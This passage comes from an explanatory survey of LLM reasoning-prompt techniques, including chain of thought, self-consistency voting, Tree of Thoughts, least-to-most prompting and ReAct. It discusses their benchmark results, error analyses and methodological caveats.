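The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the problem. In one problem, Gretchen has 110 coins, with 30 more gold than silver. LaMDA subtracted 30 from 110 to get 80 silver coins and gave 30 as the number of gold coins instead of 70. Eight of the 27 chains also contained statements that didn't follow from earlier ones or that contradicted basic facts.

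To fix the arithmetic errors, the team had a Python program recompute every equation in a chain and carry the corrected results into later equations. This raised LaMDA's score on GSM8K from 14.3% to 17.8% (17.3% in the appendix text). In the sample of 50 chains, arithmetic alone caused 8% of the wrong answers. If that had held for all wrong answers, the gain would have been about 7 points, so the sample's percentages are only rough. The same program raised PaLM's score less, from 56.9% to 58.6%.

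## Can the worked examples be left out, or many chains combined?

Chain-of-thought prompting, as Wei and colleagues introduced it, needs a person to write the exemplars and uses a single chain for each question. Other researchers found ways around both limits within months. Adding the right phrase to the prompt gets a model to write out its steps without exemplars, and taking the most common answer from many chains improves accuracy.

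### One phrase in place of the exemplars

In 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues got GPT-3 to reason by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question (*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*). Their method, zero-shot chain of thought, calls the model twice.

The first prompt contains the question, followed by the phrase as the start of the answer. In one example, the question is how many punches Joe throws in a fight of five three-minute rounds at 25 punches a minute. The model continues by reasoning that he throws 25 × 3 = 75 punches a round and 75 × 5 = 375 in the fight. The second prompt repeats all of this text, including the model's reasoning, and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence with 375.

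The second call only puts the answer into a form that a program can score. Few-shot prompts don't need it, because their worked examples all end with "The answer is" and the model copies that ending.

Kojima and colleagues ran all of these prompts on the same version of GPT-3 (accuracy in percent):

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Standard prompting, 8 exemplars | 33.8 | 15.6 |
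| Zero-shot chain of thought | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Chain of thought, 2 exemplars | 84.8 | 41.3 |
| Chain of thought, 8 exemplars | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The phrase "Let's think step by step" worked far better than eight exemplars without reasoning. Most of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting therefore came from getting GPT-3 to write steps at all, and good exemplars added a further 8 to 14 points. Badly matched exemplars did worse than the phrase alone, and GPT-3 scored only 27.0% on the arithmetic problems in MultiArith when the chains in its prompt were about common-sense questions.

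Some of the paper's other gains depend on how the researchers asked for the direct answer. On StrategyQA, the phrase raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one answer prompt, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% when the answer prompt was a plain "The answer is". These are yes-or-no questions, so 12.7% is far worse than guessing, and GPT-3 probably often failed to give a usable yes or no with the first prompt. Changing the answer prompt made little difference on the two math sets, where the direct scores rose only to 22.7% and 12.5%.

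Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. These are some of them:

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Encourages reasoning | 78.7 |
| First, | Encourages reasoning | 77.3 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Encourages reasoning | 70.3 |
| Let's think | Encourages reasoning | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | Encourages reasoning | 45.7 |
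| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |

All nine phrases that encourage reasoning helped a lot, but none of the other seven beat the direct answer by more than about a point, so extra words in the prompt don't help by themselves. The phrase doesn't have to be an instruction. "First," did almost as well as the best phrase, presumably because a list of steps is a natural way to continue it. The two differed by about 8 problems out of 600, which could easily be luck.

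The result for the phrase asking for an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because GPT-3 may have failed to reason or may have followed the instruction.

### Exemplars that the model writes itself

GPT-3 still did worse with zero-shot chain of thought than with eight good exemplars. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to close the gap without having people write exemplars. Their method, Auto-CoT, has the model answer a few questions with "Let's think step by step" and then uses those questions and chains as exemplars. Nobody checks the chains, so some are wrong.

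On MultiArith, using random questions as exemplars scored 86.2%, while using the questions most similar to the new one scored 82.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the 128 questions GPT-3 had got wrong with no exemplars, it still failed on 60 with similar exemplars and only 33 with random ones.

The reason is that similar questions lead to similar mistakes. One question asks how long a chef who has cooked 8 of 15 potatoes, at 9 minutes each, will take to cook the rest. In each of the similar exemplars, also about chefs and potatoes, GPT-3 had given the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. It made the same mistake here and answered 135 minutes. With random exemplars it correctly answered 63, even though one of them also contained a mistake, in a problem about restaurant meals.

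Auto-CoT therefore picks exemplars that differ from one another. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the questions into clusters, usually eight. From each cluster it takes the most central question that is short and has a chain of at most five steps. GPT-3's mistakes were concentrated, with an error rate of 52.3% in one of the eight MultiArith clusters, so taking one question per cluster limits how many exemplars can share a mistake. When people had written the chains, similar exemplars did better than random ones, which supports the idea that similar exemplars do harm by sharing mistakes.

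Auto-CoT matched or beat the handwritten exemplars on all ten test sets, though by a point or less on eight. It had the advantage of separate exemplars for each set, whereas most of the math sets shared one handwritten prompt. With Codex, it scored lower than the handwritten exemplars on MultiArith (93.2% against 96.8%) but higher on GSM8K (62.8% against 59.4%). The method matters less now because newer models usually do as well without exemplars.

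### Voting over many chains

Sampling, unlike greedy decoding, can produce a different chain each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used this to get better answers from the same prompt. Self-consistency samples m chains, reads off their final answers a₁ to aₘ and returns the answer with the most votes:

answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

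The term 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if chain i ends in the answer a and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the chains that end in a, regardless of their reasoning.

In one GSM8K problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. PaLM's greedy chain subtracted only the 20 miles and gave 40. Two sampled chains gave the correct answer, 25. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

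Wang and colleagues expected correct chains to agree with each other more than mistaken ones do. Whether voting helps depends on this. Suppose that each chain is right with probability 0.4. In one case, the wrong chains scatter over six different answers, each with probability 0.1. In the other, all the wrong chains give the same answer. If a random draw settles ties, the chance that the vote comes out right is:

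| Chains | Wrong answers scatter | Wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 41 | about 99% | about 10% |

Even if most chains are wrong, the right answer can still be the most common one when the errors are scattered, because it only has to appear more often than any single wrong answer. Adding chains makes the combined answer less accurate if they tend to produce the same wrong answer.

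On the math problems tested in 2022, wrong answers apparently varied enough for voting to help. With 40 chains per question, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM, from 60.1% to 78.0% for Codex and from 17.1% to 27.7% for LaMDA. Wang and colleagues tested LaMDA with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 chains and found that accuracy kept rising, but they recommend starting with 5 or 10, which give most of the gain.

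The variety of the chains mattered. Voting over 40 greedy answers from LaMDA, each produced with a different ordering of the exemplars, reached only 19.2%. Voting also works without exemplars. Kojima and colleagues report that it raised PaLM's zero-shot score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%, above the 56.9% PaLM scored with eight exemplars and a single chain.

Self-consistency needs final answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays. It also helped with short factual answers, raising PaLM's score on HotpotQA from 28.9% to 33.8%. Researchers later combined it with ReAct.

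### Searching a tree of steps

Voting compares chains only once they are finished. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had the model compare unfinished chains and drop the least promising. One of their tests was the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, a solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). At each of three steps, GPT-4 proposed possible next equations and rated whether the numbers left could still reach 24, and the search kept the best five candidates. This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, while a single chain of thought solved 4% and a vote over 100 chains solved 9%. At least one of the 100 chains was right in 49% of the games, but the correct solution rarely got the most votes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search used about 70 candidates per game with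 four model calls each, or roughly 280 calls. Yao and colleagues paid $0.74 per game, compared with $0.47 for 100 separate chains. On 100 GSM8K questions, a simpler version of the search scored 90% and a single chain 86%, so there was much less reason to pay the extra cost.

### Does voting still pay?

Voting still helps on problems that a model gets right only some of the time. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a single chain with a vote over 512 chains from open reasoning models. Voting raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 91.8% to 97.0% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics contest, and from 78.9% to 92.9% on HMMT 2025, a harder one. The HMMT set has only 30 problems, so the gain there is about four problems.

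Combining many chains can take a lot of computation. Raising the small model Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025 took 511 extra chains per question and 100 million extra tokens. Much of this computation was probably wasted, since *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) found that voting on AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, soon stopped improving as the number of chains grew.

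Combining chains can add little on easier tests, where a single chain already gets most questions right. In a small test reported in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), using 15 chains raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6% but took about 15 times as many tokens. (A second model picked the consensus answer, so this wasn't a plain vote.) *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that a vote over five samples raised GPT-5 from 97.3% to 99.0% on 1,037 questions from the US law school entrance exam. The paper calls such gains negligible, but the vote corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 mistakes and introduced no new ones. That could justify five times the computation if mistakes are serious. On a separate test of 77 questions, voting didn't help GPT-5 at all.

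Reasoning models' wrong answers agree with each other more often, which might make these models seem poorly suited to voting. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3 models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off without changing the parameters. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The match rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five test sets.

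Yet voting did not become less useful overall. Reasoning also reduced the number of problems that a model mostly got wrong, where agreement among errors does harm. Across eight models on MATH-500, voting over eight chains instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, with or without reasoning.

When questions are too hard for a model, its chains can agree on a wrong answer, and voting then makes a right answer less likely. Bahuguna (2026), *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models without reasoning training on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. A vote over 64 chains was less likely to be right than a single chain on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a few questions.

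This also makes agreement an unreliable sign that an answer is right. Wang and colleagues found that agreement correlated closely with accuracy on GSM8K. But according to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples for a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

A better way of choosing among the chains could correct only some of the majority vote's errors. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from recent mathematics contests. The vote over 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time, and the correct answer appeared among the 16 in 87.7% of cases. In more than half the cases where the vote was wrong, no chain reached the right answer.

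## How does least-to-most prompting solve problems harder than its examples?

Voting can't help when no chain reaches the correct answer. Chains often fail when a problem is longer than the exemplars, as PaLM's did with four-word names. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed least-to-most prompting for such cases. The name comes from educational psychology, where it means teaching a skill through a progressive series of prompts.

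### The two stages

In the first stage, decomposition, the model splits the problem into easier subproblems. Its prompt contains examples of such splits, followed by the new problem. In one example, the question is how old Kody is, given that Mohamed is now 60 and Kody was half Mohamed's age four years ago. The answer is a list of what to find out first: Mohamed's age now, his age four years ago, and Kody's age four years ago.

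In the second stage, the model solves the subproblems one at a time, with the original problem last. Each prompt has three parts:

- fixed exemplars that show how to solve subproblems
- the earlier subproblems with the model's own answers (none at first)
- the next subproblem

The model answers the subproblems q₁, …, qₙ in order, where qₙ is the original problem, and generates each answer aᵢ from P(aᵢ | exemplars, q₁, a₁, …, qᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁, qᵢ). A program copies the answers from one prompt to the next. Neither the decomposition stage nor the solving stage involves any training.

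Chain-of-thought prompting also has the model build on its earlier steps, but least-to-most prompting has it break the problem into subquestions before solving any of them. The model then answers each subquestion separately, and ideally none is harder than the examples in the prompt.

### A four-word list

Last-letter concatenation shows how this works. The solving prompt has only two exemplars. For "think, machine", the last letters are "k" and "e", which make "ke". For "think, machine, learning", the solution starts from the fact that "think, machine" gives "ke", and adds "g" to make "keg". The first exemplar teaches a base case and the second a recursive step:

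f(w₁, w₂) = last(w₁) + last(w₂)

f(w₁, …, wₙ) = f(w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) + last(wₙ)

Here + means joining letters. Nothing in the second rule depends on the length of the list. For "worm, jackson, widow, car", the decomposition stage produces lists of two, three and four words, and the model solves them in three prompts:

| Prompt | What follows the exemplars | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "worm, jackson" | "m" and "n" make "mn" |
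| 2 | The first list and its answer, then "worm, jackson, widow" | "mn" and "w" make "mnw" |
| 3 | Both earlier lists and their answers, then "worm, jackson, widow, car" | "mnw" and "r" make "mnwr" |

The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists as exemplars, but built "keg" from scratch out of "k", "e" and "g". With twelve words, the model therefore had to join twelve letters at once. Zhou and colleagues tested both prompts on the Codex model code-davinci-002, with 500 lists of each length. Standard prompting got every list wrong, and the other two methods scored as follows (accuracy in percent):

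| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

Chain-of-thought prompting still trailed least-to-most prompting when given more exemplars. With eight, it reached 38.4% on twelve-word lists, although its prompt was then more than four times as long as the two-exemplar prompt for least-to-most.

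Splitting the problem kept each step almost as reliable in a long list as in a short one, so least-to-most accuracy falls mainly because longer lists take more steps. A four-word list has three subproblems and a twelve-word list has eleven. If every subproblem had the same risk of error, 94.0% accuracy on four words would imply about 80% on twelve, not far above the actual 74.0%. The same calculation for chain of thought, with an equal risk for each word, gives 60%, but the actual score was 31.8%.

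The model split the lists perfectly, and the remaining errors were mostly mistakes in joining letters. In a sample of 20 failures on twelve-word lists, 19 included a joining mistake, such as combining "dte" and "w" to get "dte".

### How good is the SCAN result?

SCAN is a benchmark of more than 20,000 commands in a small artificial language. The task is to translate each command into actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In its hardest version, the length split, the test commands require longer action sequences than any in the training data.

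Least-to-most prompting breaks "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model translates these in turn, and each translation can reuse the ones before it. This gave much higher accuracy on the length split for all three models that Zhou and colleagues tested:

| Model | Least-to-most | Chain of thought | Standard prompting |
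|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| text-davinci-002 (100 commands only) | 76.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| code-davinci-001 | 60.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract credits the 99.7% to "just 14 exemplars" and contrasts this with specialised systems that train on over 15,000 examples. The prompts also include eight other exemplars that show how to split commands. The researchers wrote the 14 to cover the meaning of the whole command language. This is feasible because SCAN has only 20 grammar rules and about 20 words, as Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*. The prompt lays out rules that a trained system has to work out from examples nobody chose for that purpose.

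A script also helps the model by expanding its shorthand output, such as "LOOK" * 3, into actions. This help matters little, because code-davinci-002 could expand the shorthand itself with 99.7% accuracy after a few examples.

The comparison with trained systems is therefore lopsided, but the one with chain of thought is fairly sound because both prompts contained the same 14 exemplars. Chain of thought scored 16.2%. The difference in scores came from the eight exemplars that showed how to split a problem and from solving the pieces in order.

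Weaker models benefited too, but they made more kinds of mistakes. Seven of 20 code-davinci-001 failures involved splitting the command wrongly, which code-davinci-002 never did. Splitting a problem also doesn't help much if the model can't do the individual steps. On last-letter concatenation, code-davinci-001 scored only 19.6% on four words, even with four least-to-most exemplars.

### Problems that are harder to split

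Word lists and SCAN commands have an obvious structure. Zhou and colleagues also tried GSM8K and numerical questions from DROP, a test of reading comprehension with a separate category for passages about football:

| Questions | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| DROP, football | 59.56 | 73.42 |
| DROP, other | 74.77 | 82.45 |
| GSM8K, all | 60.87 | 62.39 |
| GSM8K, 2 steps | 76.68 | 74.53 |
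| GSM8K, 3 steps | 67.29 | 68.91 |
| GSM8K, 4 steps | 59.39 | 59.73 |
| GSM8K, 5 or more steps | 39.07 | 45.23 |

The gains on DROP are large, probably because most of its questions are easy to split. To find what percentage of a town's people did not report two or more races, for example, the model only has to find the percentage who did and subtract it from 100. However, the least-to-most prompts had five or six examples of splitting and three of solving, while the chain-of-thought prompts had three examples in total, so some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

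For GSM8K, the least-to-most prompt had a single two-step exemplar, and the model split and solved each problem in one pass. Least-to-most prompting solved about 20 more of the 1,319 problems than chain of thought, a difference that could be luck. The results by length are more informative. Least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems, which are no longer than the exemplar, and its clearest gain was on problems with five or more steps.

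Least-to-most prompting lost its advantage on GSM8K when Zhou and colleagues used better prompts, with carefully written solutions to several problems from the training data. It scored 68.01%, and chain of thought scored 68.61%. They say this happened because most test problems no longer needed more steps than the exemplars did.

An earlier draft of the paper had a mistake in one of the four chain-of-thought exemplars. The problem was to find how much change Sandy gets from $20, but the solution stopped at the $17 she spent and never reached the $3 in change. With this mistake, chain of thought scored 62.77%, which made least-to-most prompting look five points better. The missing step therefore affected the score more than the choice between the two methods did.

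Splitting a problem is often harder than solving its parts. Zhou and colleagues report that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed once they wrote the split by hand. They find this unsurprising, since a person who has broken a math problem into solvable parts has essentially solved it. Prompts for splitting also don't transfer well between subjects. Examples that split math word problems about apples don't teach a model how to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires finding out when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared.

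Splitting can get harder even within one kind of task. In *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language Conversion* (2025), every model tested got worse at splitting when more of the test items combined familiar parts in ways the exemplars hadn't shown. Least-to-most prompting needs the model to generalise in this way, so the perfect splitting of word lists is probably a best case.

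### Other ways to split a problem

Plan-and-solve prompting tells the model to split up the problem, without giving it exemplars. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. A longer version also tells the model to pick out the relevant numbers and take care with calculations. On GPT-3, average accuracy across six sets of math problems was 70.4% with the original phrase, 72.9% with the planning prompt and 76.7% with the longer version. Chain-of-thought prompting with eight exemplars (four for one of the sets) averaged 77.6%.

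The longer version's advantage is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried several wordings and reported the best score. On AQuA, for instance, three wordings scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and they reported 46.0% in the main results.

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems. With the longer version, missing steps caused 7 wrong answers instead of 12, and calculation errors caused 5 instead of 7. Misunderstandings of the problem caused 27 with either version. A plan can help the model include a step, but it doesn't help if the model has misread the question.

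Self-ask, which Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits a question into parts while answering it. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original. Press and colleagues wanted to narrow what they called the compositionality gap, which is the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those where it gets every part right. For example, a model may correctly answer that John Boyne wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and that Boyne was born in 1971, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

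The gap persists in newer models that answer directly. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured it on four tasks with 100 questions each, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). Reasoning before answering helped some models more than others. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for the reasoning model o4-mini, but it only fell from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Since OpenAI doesn't publish how its models work, it's hard to say how much of the difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini comes from reasoning.

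Decomposed prompting gives each kind of subproblem its own prompt. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) compares the method to a computer program that calls functions from a library. One prompt, the decomposer, produces the next subproblem and names a handler for it. The handler can be another prompt with its own exemplars, a further decomposer, or a tool such as a search engine. Least-to-most prompting lists all the subproblems at the start, whereas the decomposer receives each answer before producing the next subproblem.

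Decomposed prompting helps when a single step is too hard for the model. GPT-3 struggled to find the third letter of a word, for example, so Khot and colleagues built a handler that numbers the letters and then picks the third. On joining the third letters of up to five words, their method's accuracy stayed close to 100% and beat both chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts that described the same procedure. The prompt that splits up the problem can also call itself. To reverse a long list, it halves the list until the pieces have three items, reverses each piece and joins them in the opposite order.

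Some of the paper's gains come from extracting the model's answers more reliably, without any change in its reasoning. A program originally looked for the words "answer is" and failed when the model phrased its conclusion differently. Replacing it with a second prompt that extracted the final answer from the chain of thought raised accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems from 36% to 50.6%.

Drozdov and colleagues extended least-to-most prompting to more realistic language. In CFQ, one of their test sets, the model must translate English questions into database queries. The approach used for SCAN fails on CFQ because sentences are harder to split than commands and the vocabulary is too large for one prompt to cover. The translation of a phrase also depends on its context. For example, "art director" is translated as a link between a person and a film in one question and as a person's occupation in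 another.

Dynamic least-to-most prompting uses a series of prompts to analyse a question's grammar. It then builds simpler but complete sentences, so that each phrase keeps some context. For every question, a program selects between 4 and 35 exemplars with similar phrases and structure from a pool of 1,000. The model translates the simpler sentences first and the full question last.

This version of least-to-most prompting scored 95.0% on CFQ, against 90.9% for the best trained system, with a pool of exemplars that was about 1% of the training data. On a sample of 500 questions, it scored 94.4%, while chain of thought scored 87.2% even with a vote over 16 outputs. The two methods also chose their exemplars differently, so splitting the problem may not account for the whole difference. The result shows that the approach can work beyond toy languages, but people first had to design a grammar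 analysis for the task.

### Do newer models need the split?

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, took the difficulty of finding a split out of the comparison. They prepared a correct split for each of 1,433 factual questions, checked every one by hand, and tested nine models without access to search. The models answered directly, received all the subquestions in one prompt, or received them one at a time in separate prompts. Here are four of the larger models on two of the six question sets, with accuracy in that order:

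| Model | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 / 58.5 / 61.0 | 23.0 / 25.8 / 26.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.5 / 72.3 / 68.3 | 24.5 / 34.1 / 31.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 / 87.0 / 86.9 | 47.5 / 52.5 / 45.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.6 / 87.8 / 87.0 | 53.9 / 54.3 / 46.1 |

The two open models often gained a lot from the split. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gained little on most sets and sometimes did worse. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models have learned to do the necessary steps without the split.

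However, the models had different baselines. GPT-5.1 ran with reasoning on, so it had already done some reasoning before its "direct" answer, while the open models were told to answer in one step. Some of the open models' gain may therefore come simply from writing intermediate answers, as in chain of thought, and some from exemplars that only the split prompts included. GPT-5.1's loss on MuSiQue also isn't good evidence against least-to-most prompting. In the one-at-a-time version, each prompt contained only one subquestion, with earlier answers filled in, and left out the original question and previous steps, which least-to-most prompting includes.

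Splitting a question into subquestions can still be useful for checking an answer. When a model's direct answer disagreed with the one it reached through subquestions, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. Madhwal and colleagues used this disagreement to decide when a model should answer "I don't know", and their method detected errors better than the standard methods they compared it with.

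Newer models also don't always follow a good split. One test in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) asks a model whether a string of digits contains more 1s than 0s. Counting the 1s one at a time would solve it, but GPT-5.2 tried to jump straight to the total in its written answer, even when the prompt told it to count. It probably did count when it used internal reasoning, judging by how the number of tokens grew with the length of the string. The paper conjectures, but doesn't test, that explicit guidance on splitting could still help where the right steps are less obvious or the model is more likely to take a shortcut.

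## How does ReAct combine reasoning with actions, and where do its gains come from?

Splitting a question into parts doesn't help if the model lacks the facts that the parts ask for. Chain-of-thought prompting has the same weakness, because the model can build a sensible argument on a date it has made up. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had PaLM 540B look facts up on Wikipedia as it reasoned. The name joins "reasoning" and "acting". (Shunyu Yao, the first author, later led the work on Tree of Thoughts too.)

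### A thought as a kind of action

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent, a system that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ from a set A of possible actions. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything that has happened so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent's policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action aₜ in the context cₜ. The right action can depend on the context in a complicated way, yet the agent has to choose it without intermediate steps, much like a model that must answer 17 × 24 immediately.

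ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is language. The agent can now choose either an ordinary action or a piece of text, which is a thought. A thought âₜ changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. It only makes the context longer:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

An action from A goes to the environment, and the next context includes both the action and the resulting observation. Here the agent is a language model, so the context is the text so far. A program carries out the model's actions and adds the observations to that text.

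L contains every possible piece of text, so learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be very hard. Yao and colleagues instead rely on what a large model already knows about language and prompt it with a few exemplars. Each exemplar is the complete trajectory of a person who solved the task and typed their thoughts alongside their actions.

### Looking up an answer

For question answering, the model has three actions:

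- search[name] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or suggests similar names if there is no such page
- lookup[text] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the text, like the "find" function in a browser
- finish[answer] ends the attempt

The search tool ReAct used was much weaker than the best search systems of the time, because Yao and colleagues wanted the model to have to reason about what to look for.

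One of their six exemplars for HotpotQA is about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that its eastern sector extends into. In shortened form, the trajectory is:

| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the orogeny, then the area, then the elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | It built mountains in and around Colorado |
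| This leaves out the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions |
| Try the American region | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| That answers the question | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

The first thought is a plan that splits the question into parts, much as least-to-most prompting does. Later thoughts extract facts from the observations and set the next step when a search doesn't return the needed information. A plan made entirely in advance couldn't have included the fourth step, because only the search result showed that "High Plains" was ambiguous.

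In question answering, the model writes a thought before every action. Games can take dozens of actions, so the model writes thoughts only occasionally and decides when to do so. In one example in the prompt, the task is to put a clean lettuce on a dining table. The player first writes a plan and lists likely places for a lettuce. It then checks the fridge and the table without writing a thought, and writes the next one only after finding a lettuce. The game program replies "OK." to each thought, which adds no information.

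### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims that the model must label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They made the other prompts by deleting parts of the same exemplars. Chain of thought lost the actions and observations, the act-only prompt lost the thoughts, and standard prompting lost all of these. The table gives accuracy in percent with PaLM 540B:

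| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, backed up by self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, backed up by ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained system | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly lower than chain of thought and even standard prompting. These gaps mean little, since ReAct with the same model scored 29.4% on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions in the paper's appendix. But the lower scores don't fit Yao and Cao's (2022) summary of the results in *ReAct*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, where they wrote that the method "systematically outperforms reasoning and acting only paradigms".

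On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. The act-only prompt already beat chain of thought by 2.6 points, so more than half of ReAct's lead came with access to Wikipedia alone. Adding thoughts to the actions raised scores by 2.0 points on FEVER and 1.7 on HotpotQA.

The FEVER claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010 shows how a thought can help. With chain of thought, the model called the claim true. With the act-only prompt, it searched for the film but still answered that the claim was supported. With ReAct, it searched, wrote that the film was from 2007, and correctly rejected the claim.

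Another claim is that Soyuz was part of the American space program. With ReAct, the model searched for Soyuz and then for the American program. Neither result mentioned the other topic, so it answered that there wasn't enough information. With chain of thought, it correctly stated that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft, but then digressed to the International Space Station and wrongly answered that the claim was supported.

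The best results came from combining ReAct with self-consistency. One version starts with ReAct and falls back on self-consistency if the model hasn't answered within seven steps (five for FEVER). The other starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets less than half the votes, a sign that the model may not know the facts.

Much of the improvement comes from self-consistency's voting. On HotpotQA, self-consistency alone gained 4.0 points over a single chain, and combining it with ReAct added another 1.7. On FEVER, self-consistency gained 4.1 points and adding ReAct gained another 4.2. The combinations needed only three to five chains to match self-consistency with 21.

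### Invented facts and bad searches

ReAct and chain of thought got similar scores on HotpotQA but failed in different ways. Yao and colleagues took about 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method and labelled them by hand. These are the causes of the wrong answers, in percent:

| Cause | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| Reasoning errors | 47 | 16 |
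| Search found nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Right answer, different wording from the reference | 29 | 28 |

The model using chain of thought was asked when a journal from an organisation in the Bronx first appeared, and it answered 1916 instead of the reference answer, 1909. This kind of failure didn't occur in the ReAct sample, presumably because the model could look up facts on Wikipedia.

But ReAct made the model worse at reasoning. One question lists nine people from the cast of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The model started searching for the nine people one at a time, although looking up the show would have been quicker. It also often got stuck repeating the same thought and action, which Yao and colleagues counted as a reasoning error. They suspect greedy decoding caused this. A useless search result could also disrupt the model's reasoning,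 and it then had trouble recovering.
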